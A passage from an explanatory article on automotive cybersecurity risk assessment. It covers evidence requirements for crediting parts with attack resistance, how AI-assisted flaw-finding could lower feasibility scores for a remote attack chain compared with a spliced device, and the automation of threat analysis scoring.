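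The paper's remedy is to require evidence before crediting a part with resistance to attack. A very low feasibility rating implies that the protection is strong, even if nobody has tested it. When the impact is major or severe, and a successful attack could either spread to other cars or defeat a check that other protections depend on, the car maker would have to show test results. Until then, assessors would assume that the part has no special resistance. This should prevent some wishful scoring, but the paper doesn't measure whether different analysts using its method reach the same result.

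### When scores go out of date

A score also depends on the tools available at the time of the assessment, so it can change even if the car doesn't. The remote chain gets 19 points for time and 8 for expertise because several experts would need more than six months. If AI tools let one expert find the necessary flaws within a month, those scores would fall to 4 and 6. The total would drop from 35 to 18, and the feasibility rating would rise from very low to medium. If an attacker who was proficient but not an expert could do it in a week, the total would be 12 and the rating would be high.

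Such progress would affect the spliced device less. AI tools might speed up its design, but the attacker would still need time alone with the car. If design time fell to a month and one expert could do the work, the device would still score 30 points, which rates as very low feasibility.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* recommends reconsidering earlier decisions when the car's design changes, when new kinds of attacker become relevant, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar part. But flaws could generally become easier to find without prompting a review, since attackers don't usually publish what they find. Car makers would also need to repeat their assessments regularly, using the best tools available to attackers at the time.

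Automation could reduce the work of rating each route. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* describes DefenseWeaver, a tool that scores the individual steps of an attack and then combines them. Such a tool could apply the same rules to every car, but it would also repeat any mistake in those rules.

Someone still has to act on the new scores. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN's vehicle-safety working party in May 2026 what should happen when a manufacturer stops operating and can no longer meet its safety duties for cars already on the road.
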